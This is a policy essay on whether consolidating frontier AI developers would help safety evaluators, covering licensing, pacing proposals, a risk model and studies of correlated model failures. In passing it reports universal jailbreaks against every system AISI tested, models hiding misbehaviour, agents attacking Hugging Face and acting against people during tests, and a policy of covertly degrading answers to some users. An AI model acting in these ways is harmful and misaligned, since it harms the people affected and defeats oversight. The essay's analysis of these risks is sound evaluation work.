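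A surviving company might well release more models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not the best source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Cost is another reason to expect this. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek point out that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can make one each.

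### Why few companies build frontier models anyway

Even without a policy to reduce the number of companies, the frontier market tends towards a few. Vipra and Korinek attribute this mainly to costs. Training a leading model is very expensive (one estimate for GPT-4 was over $100 million), while answering one more question costs very little. A company's average cost therefore falls as it gains customers, and a newcomer with few customers can't match its prices.

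The newcomer also needs scarce inputs. Large technology companies hold much of the useful private data, advanced chips are in short supply, and the best engineers already work for the leading companies, which increasingly keep their methods secret. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the top of the market tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve it more cheaply than several. They expect intense competition among less advanced models, which cost less to build.

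Forethought doubts that these pressures would lead to a single company. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and the market brings in $25 billion. Two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit, but if a third joined them, all three would lose money. This ignores price competition, which would shrink the revenue. Antitrust law also works against monopoly.

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main frontier developers. The same three companies made all ten of the 2026 launches counted earlier, so a market with few companies can still produce many models.

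### Licences

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to train or release a frontier model. Amodei's recent proposals come close to this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In November he proposed extending that power to training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and national security, and for loss of control. Only frontier companies would have to comply.

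Licences would give evaluators more work at first, because somebody has to examine an application before refusing it. The number of models would fall only if the regulator refused many applications or the cost deterred companies from applying. Vipra and Korinek note that compliance has large fixed costs, which big companies can afford more easily. But small companies seldom build frontier models, so deterring them would save evaluators little time.

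The main benefit of a licence is that it gives evaluators access. A company that needs approval can't launch until it has provided that access, whether there are three developers or thirty.

Critics see licences as protection for the companies already at the top. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only rich, established companies could meet the requirements. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it off. Both critics oppose the whole proposal, but Vipra and Korinek, who favour regulation, also worry about regulatory capture.

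### A single Western project

Governments could combine the West's leading laboratories into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people do. Forethought thinks this merger would be "probably net bad", but is very unsure.

Ending competition between Western companies would remove one reason to rush. Forethought thinks the effect might be modest, because teams inside a single project could still race one another, and because regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and some publish safety research to look more responsible.

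The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and so leave more time to slow down later. But China might pool its own computing power in response, and it would be politically hard to pause a project set up to beat China. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would attract more serious attacks.

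Forethought's main objection is that the project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival and close ties to the US government, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, such as someone secretly training the models to serve a small group. Forethought hasn't seen a plan to prevent this that looks robust enough. It might change its mind if several companies proved impossible to secure against theft, or if regulation failed to restrain them.

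Evaluators would have only one organisation to get to know. If allied governments shared control, their institutes might also gain a right to the access they now have to request from American companies. But evaluators might not have fewer models to test. In one design Forethought suggests, the project trains and safety-tests the base models, and many private companies fine-tune them and sell access. Evaluators would then have one base model and perhaps dozens of commercial versions to test. Government institutes would also be judging their own government's project, which is an awkward position for an independent examiner.

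Forethought also describes keeping several projects but requiring each to get a central body's approval before it trains a much more capable model. One reply is that this is already centralisation, because rules strict enough to stop a race would put one authority in charge of who may train which models, when and by what methods.

The reply is right about decisions, since having several companies would not help much if that authority were careless or captured. But the companies would still have their own experts, computers and customers. If one hid a problem, people at the others would have the knowledge to spot it and a motive to speak up. Strict regulation of several companies is therefore quite different from a single project, at least for an evaluator who depends on what insiders reveal.

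### Mergers and cooperation

AI Impacts would like companies that do the same job to merge, while different stages of production stay separate. It imagines an industry in which one company makes the chips, another makes the operating systems, a third collects data, a fourth trains base models and a fifth fine-tunes them. None has a rival, so any of them could slow the others down if it became alarmed. If one company owned every stage, any slowdown would depend on that company's caution.

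Only one company would then be training base models, but it could keep several product lines. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, and was still releasing models quickly in autumn 2026. The merger may not have increased the number of models, since the whole industry sped up, but it didn't keep the number low.

Mergers between leading developers would also face legal resistance. Vipra and Korinek want antitrust authorities to have stronger powers to stop AI companies buying potential rivals. As a last resort, they would break companies up by function, as the United States did with the telephone company AT&T. Such a breakup need not create more frontier models, since a developer might have to sell its data centres but keep training the same models.

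Developers could save evaluators some work by cooperating rather than by building fewer models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources. If two companies used the same test for deception, an outside evaluator would have one method to check instead of two.

Here too antitrust law is an obstacle, because rivals that coordinate may be accused of collusion. An article in Lawfare proposes that US authorities promise to judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which means weighing its benefits against any harm to competition rather than treating it as automatically illegal.

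### Limits on open weights

Stopping developers from publishing the weights of powerful models would spare evaluators the demanding worst-case tests needed before the weights are released. It would save little work on derivative models, since nobody examines most of them.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* reads Amodei's proposals as a restriction on open models, because the government could block any that failed its safety tests. It compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for cheap generics. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic's and OpenAI's businesses, which would give both companies a commercial reason to want limits.

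Limits would also reduce evaluators' access. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and the developer can't withdraw it after release. This allowed the British and American institutes to examine Kimi K3. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights but kept building models, Western evaluators would know less about those models.

### What evaluators gain and lose when developers disappear

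If there were fewer developers, evaluators could get to know each one better. Placing six evaluators inside each of ten companies would take 60 people, who could form teams of 20 if there were only three companies. They would also have fewer sets of safeguards to learn, and fewer model architectures if the developers let them see the architectures, which METR's staff inside Anthropic cannot do.

A developer with fewer rivals might also give evaluators longer access, because it would lose less by waiting. But Chinese rivals would remain, and Freedom Bunker reports that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

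Evaluators would also have fewer models to compare. METR relied partly on the trend across earlier models to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing developers is useful too, because if one of three manages to monitor all its internal agents, the other two can't easily claim that it is impractical. When water companies in England and Wales want to merge, competition authorities consider the loss of a company to compare, because the water regulator relies on such comparisons.

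Dependence on a single developer would weaken a government's threat to block a model. Vipra and Korinek warn that a company can cut off customers who have built their businesses on its model. A regulator would face a similar problem if hospitals, banks and its own government all relied on one developer, because blocking that developer's next model could hurt all of them. With three developers, some customers could switch. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, which may help explain why FAA managers sometimes sided with the company on the 737 MAX.

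### Has the number of developers affected access?

Evaluators' access changed a great deal in 2026, although the number of leading American developers stayed almost the same. More companies agreed to government testing in May, AISI lost access to some new models in September, and by November outside evaluators were working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Company promises and White House policy caused these changes.

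Rivalry seems to have helped at least once. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators the same day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He is praising his own company's strategy, but a company without rivals would not face this pressure.

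Rivalry also gives companies secrets to protect. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* cites this as one reason embedded evaluators have less access than the companies promised, since guarding intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying.

Legal power may matter more than rivalry or goodwill. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such penalties behind it at Anthropic.

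This evidence shows that access can improve or collapse while the number of developers stays the same. It doesn't show how evaluators would fare if several developers disappeared, because that hasn't happened.

### Slower release with the same developers

If all five companies in the earlier table released half as often, evaluators would have twice as long for each model and would still have five companies to compare. It would also happen less often that a model went untested because no team was available, as in the earlier example with two teams.

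The idea predates the events of 2026. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which developers pause together when one of them finds sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause after such a finding.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that companies slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and protect their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

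1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The plan would keep several developers, and evaluators would need to check that each one keeps to the agreed pace. That checking would take up some of the time that slower release saves.

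Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) favors a narrower version, in which companies develop models as fast as they like but test them thoroughly before wide release, as drug companies do. This would ease the pressure on pre-deployment testing, but companies could meanwhile use increasingly capable models internally. Amodei's later proposals address this by requiring a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

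Anthropic has tried some of this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will delay its next model's main training beyond January 2027 if its safety work isn't ready by then. It has moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. That is half the length of the four-week test in the earlier example, so outside evaluators could do little more than a first round of tests.

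If a company released models only once a year and progress didn't slow, each model would be much less familiar to evaluators, and they would need some of the extra days to catch up. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 1.6-fold in three months and nearly sixfold in a year.

The bigger difficulty is getting everyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. One leading company has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same,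 according to Lawfare, but such an agreement could break antitrust law.

Governments have shown little enthusiasm for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one and that China's *Global Times* called the September plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, to make the risk very small. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international agreement.

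## Would deeper examination of fewer models lower the total risk?

Deeper examination of fewer models would lower the total risk considerably if testing finds most dangerous defects and one unsafe model is enough to cause a catastrophe. If many defects escape testing, most of the benefit comes from having fewer models that could go wrong rather than from examining each one for longer. Relying on fewer models also raises the chance that a single missed defect affects everybody at once. Having several models gives some protection against this, but less than it seems, because models from different developers often fail in the same way.

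### A simple model of the risk

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose *N* models each get an equal share of total use, and evaluators divide a total time *H* equally among them, so each examination lasts *h* = *H*/*N*. Each model has a dangerous defect with probability *q*, independently of the others. An examination of length *h* misses the defect with probability e^(−*h*/*t*), and developers repair every defect that evaluators find.

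The quantity *t* sets how fast testing works. Evaluators have a 63% chance of finding a defect within time *t* and an 86% chance within 2*t*. The probability that a model reaches the public with its defect is:

*p* = *q* × e^(−*h*/*t*)

Let *q* be 0.2 and *H*/*t* be 4. A single model gets all the evaluators' time, so they miss a defect with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and *p* is 0.4%. With four models, each gets a quarter of the time, so the probability of missing a defect rises to e⁻¹, or 37%, and *p* rises to 7.4%. For *N* models, the chance that at least one has a missed defect is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance that they all do is *p*ᴺ.

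The last two columns of the table make a gloomier assumption, that half of all defects escape any amount of testing.

| Measure | One model | Four models | One model, half of defects untestable | Four models, half of defects untestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of use exposed to a missed defect | 0.4% | 7.4% | 10% | 14% |
| Chance of at least one missed defect | 0.4% | 26% | 10% | 44% |
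| Chance that all use is exposed | 0.4% | 0.003% | 10% | 0.04% |

The expected share of use is the right measure for harms that grow in proportion to use. If a defect makes a model give bad medical advice, doubling the number of users roughly doubles the harm.

The chance of missing a defect in at least one model matters when one bad model is enough to cause harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try all four models and use whichever one helps, even if the other three refuse.

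The chance that all use is exposed matters when society can cope with a partial failure but not a total one. If four banks run on the same model and it fails, nobody can pay through any of them, whereas if each bank ran on a different model, people could still pay through the other three.

With one model, the three measures are equal because either everyone is exposed or no one is. Replacing four models with one therefore lowers the first two measures and raises the third.

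Many real harms probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose harm grows with the square of the share of use exposed, so that a total failure is 16 times as bad as a failure of one model in four. If testing can find every defect, one model is still safer, with an expected harm of 0.4% of the worst case against 2.2% for four models. If half of defects are untestable, four models are safer, with an expected harm of 4.8% against 10% for one. The better choice can change with the quality of the tests, even when everyone agrees on how harm grows.

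### How much of the benefit comes from deeper testing?

In this example, going from four models to one leaves fewer models that could be defective and gives the remaining model four times as much testing. To separate these effects, suppose evaluators still spend only *t* on the one remaining model.

If testing can find every defect, having fewer models cuts the chance of at least one missed defect from 26% to 7.4%, and deeper testing cuts it further to 0.4%. If half of all defects cannot be found by testing, fewer models cut the chance from 44% to 14%, and deeper testing cuts it to 10%. In the second case, deeper testing accounts for less than 4 of the 34 percentage points, so the case for fewer models would rest mostly on a different argument, that every additional model is another chance for something to go wrong.

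Evaluators could also spend four times as long testing all four models. If tests can find every defect, the expected exposure would fall to 0.4%, the same as with one model, and the chance of at least one missed defect would fall to 1.5%. Hiring more evaluators would then reduce risk nearly as much as having fewer models. But if tests can't find half of defects, the chance of at least one missed defect would still be 35%. More evaluators are therefore a poor substitute for fewer models if tests are weak and one bad model is enough to cause serious harm.

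The benefit of having fewer models also depends on the total testing time. If every defect is findable and evaluators have a tenth of the original time, the expected exposure is 13% for one model and 18% for four, so concentrating the time helps only modestly. With ten times the original time, the exposure is close to zero in both cases. Having fewer models improves testing most when evaluators have enough time to examine one model well but not four.

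The example leaves out three important factors. Real models have different numbers of users, and a model with few users can be the most dangerous. The probability of a defect may also change with the number of developers, for instance if rivalry makes them careless. And if people discover a defect after release, having other models to switch to would limit the harm.

### If every developer's model has the same defect

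So far each model's defects have been independent. At the other extreme, suppose there is again a 20% chance of a defect that testing can find, but the defect appears in all four models or in none.

If four teams each examine one model and don't share findings, each has a 37% chance of missing the defect. The chance that all four miss it is e⁻⁴, the same as for one team that spends four times as long on a single model, so having four models no longer gives any protection against a total failure. The chance that all use is exposed rises to 0.4%, from 0.003% when defects were independent.

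If the teams do share their findings, a defect found in one model leads to a repair in all four. The teams are then in effect searching together for one defect, and all three measures are 0.4%. When the models have the same defects, evaluators who share their findings do no worse with four models to examine than with fewer.

In reality, models probably share some defects but not all. If half of defects are untestable, as in the earlier case, and one defect in ten is common to all four models, the chance that all use is exposed rises from 0.04% to about 1%, which is still far below the 10% for a single model. If half of defects are common, the chance is about 5%. Even a small proportion of shared defects accounts for nearly all of the risk that all use is exposed.

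The answer therefore depends heavily on how many defects extra testing finds and how often different models share them.

### What does extra testing time find?

The ideal evidence would be a record of how many dangerous defects evaluators found in each week of testing, but no such record seems to be public. The closest substitute is research on how much models' test scores improve with more computing power.

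McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. They set compute limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual on five of the sets and let models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether an answer was correct. Scores on research-level mathematics, command-line tasks and expert questions from many subjects kept rising well past the usual limits, but scores on the healthcare questions mentioned earlier did not.

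In cyber-attack tests, some abilities appeared only in long runs. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its short cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit when AISI first tested it, so the result understated its ability.

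These gains came from very large increases in computing. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved scores on software tasks by about 25%. Halving the number of models would only double the time evaluators have for each one. If every doubling of the token limit brings the same gain, one doubling would improve scores by about 7%. Evaluators can also buy more computing without reducing the number of models, since most test runs are cheap.

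Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. AISI suspects that it helps less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. This suggests that *t* varies with what is being tested. Longer runs may reveal a lot about cyber-attacks but rather little about medical advice. The experiments also measured abilities, and a model can have a dangerous ability without misusing it or helping anyone else misuse it.

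Safeguard tests come closer to measuring defects. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These techniques defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, finding one took minutes for an earlier generation of models and several hours for a later one.

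Several hours is short compared with a four-week examination. If *t* were seven hours, a red team would have less than a 1% chance of finding nothing in a 35-hour week. Evaluators therefore don't need fewer models to learn that a safeguard can fail, but they might need more time to find all the ways it can fail. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and nobody knows how many were left.

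Longer testing could still be worthwhile if each repair makes the next attack harder. The rise from minutes to hours shows that developers can make attacks much harder, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from outside testing.

Some defects, such as misbehaviour that a model has learned to hide, may escape detection no matter how long testing lasts. The columns with untestable defects are the better guide for these. Nobody knows what share of all defects they make up, and the 50% in the example is not based on evidence.

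### Do different models fail in the same way?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, using programs written by 27 programmers at two universities, and found that the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

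Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. The task was to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They used 23 models from several developers to write it in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed a first screening. They then ran each of the 48 on a million random inputs.

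At least two programs failed on 429 of the same inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies.

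Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. Combining them protected very well against one unusually bad program but much less against the mistake that many programs shared. However, the experiment used only one task, and more than half of the programs never failed.

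Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much larger study, with 224 programming problems and twelve models. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, they would share 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 failure on average if the failures were independent. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, this rose to 72%.

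They also simulated voting among groups of five programs. Groups from different models achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Shared failures accounted for the lost improvement.

The same pattern appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random.

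Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If all the employers used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If each employer chose applicants independently and at random, the figure would be about 0.3%. When each employer picked a model at random, it was about 20%. Some rejected applicants were presumably a bad fit, so not every rejection was an error. But the result suggests that using a variety of models removes much of the risk of being rejected everywhere, though the risk remains well above the level for independent choices.

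Forecasting provides a third kind of evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the problem, because an outcome that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models were also fairly old. Spiro suggests that the models may make similar errors because they learn from much the same internet text, go through similar later training and have similar designs.

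It isn't clear whether shared failures will become more or less common. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, so both could be right.

None of these experiments measured dangerous defects, which may be more or less similar across models than wrong answers are. Some attacks do carry over, such as those that programmers devised with Llama's weights and used against closed models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites earlier research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, especially when the models had similar internals. Different developers' safety techniques may also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies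 from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concludes, from theoretical analysis rather than experiments, that many of the conditions that make one technique fail would make others fail too.

Shared failures also affect evaluators who use AI in testing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes how, when similar models write, defend and test a piece of software, the first may introduce a flaw that the second overlooks and the third never checks for. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. If only one developer remained, evaluators would have no other developer's AI to check its models with, so they might spend longer on each model and still miss the same problems.

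### The case that one unsafe model is enough

Several dangers fit this description. An attacker can choose the least protected model. A model that spreads out of its developer's control could harm people who never used it, however safe other companies had made their own models. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a small-scale case of one company's AI causing trouble for another organisation.

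Anderljung and colleagues propose licensing and testing, which fits this view. They argue that abilities can improve unpredictably, so regulation that lets developers deploy a model without enough testing may fail to prevent severe harm. On this view, it makes sense to focus on the chance of missing at least one defect, which increases with each additional frontier model.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, disagrees. He argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than a computer maker can guarantee nobody will use its computers for blackmail. A company can restrict what the public does with a model, but its own staff still have the full version, and so does anyone who steals it. Restricting access also makes the model more attractive to steal.

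Howard would regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He claims that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This is less reassuring now that agents have acted against real people and organisations during AISI's tests, before anyone had deployed them as a product. His point about theft is stronger, and it suggests examining a company's security may matter as much as examining its model for longer.

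If one unsafe model is enough to cause the harm, a government would also need to reduce the number of unsafe models everywhere. Suppose a country has the four models in the original example and two untested models appear abroad, each with the same 20% chance of a dangerous defect. If the country goes from four models to one, the chance of at least one missed defect falls from 53% to 36%. That reduction is useful, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the two foreign models.

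### The case that concentration is the danger

Other writers worry more about everyone depending on the same system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the previous year's warning that one fault could spread through many industries. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024), an account of a meeting of 27 scholars and digital-rights advocates, reports that some of them feared a concentrated market would have "too few points of failure".

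Howard summarises five risks that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised in 2023 about licensing that leaves only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Two concern dependence on the same systems, which could make security failures worse and give people the same bad outcome wherever they go. The other three are that a few companies would decide what speech is acceptable, influence what people believe and gain sway over their regulators.

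Several models may share the same defects, which would weaken the concern about depending on fewer of them. The programming experiments partly support this point, but combining different models still prevented many failures. Reducing the number of models would give up that protection, although it is unknown how much four models protect against the most dangerous defects.

Better testing does less to address the worry about power. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that allowed the company's product to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects mainly that the company thought the decision was its to make. A longer search for dangerous defects would not address that objection, because the model would be doing what its developer intended.

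Konwinski also questions whether the time available for examination is fixed. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a publicly and privately funded research commons where scientists could work with the most advanced models without joining a private company. If having more developers attracted enough outside researchers to quadruple the total testing time, each of the four models in the example would get as much testing time as the single model.

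That could work for defects that testing can find, but more models do not automatically bring more researchers. Ten companies that keep their models closed may attract less outside scrutiny than one that gives a thousand researchers access. Publishing the weights would let many more people look for faults, but it would also let attackers exploit faults that the developer could no longer fix in every copy. Konwinski himself says he does not want openness at all costs. His argument is therefore strongest as a case for giving more people access to frontier models, however many there are.
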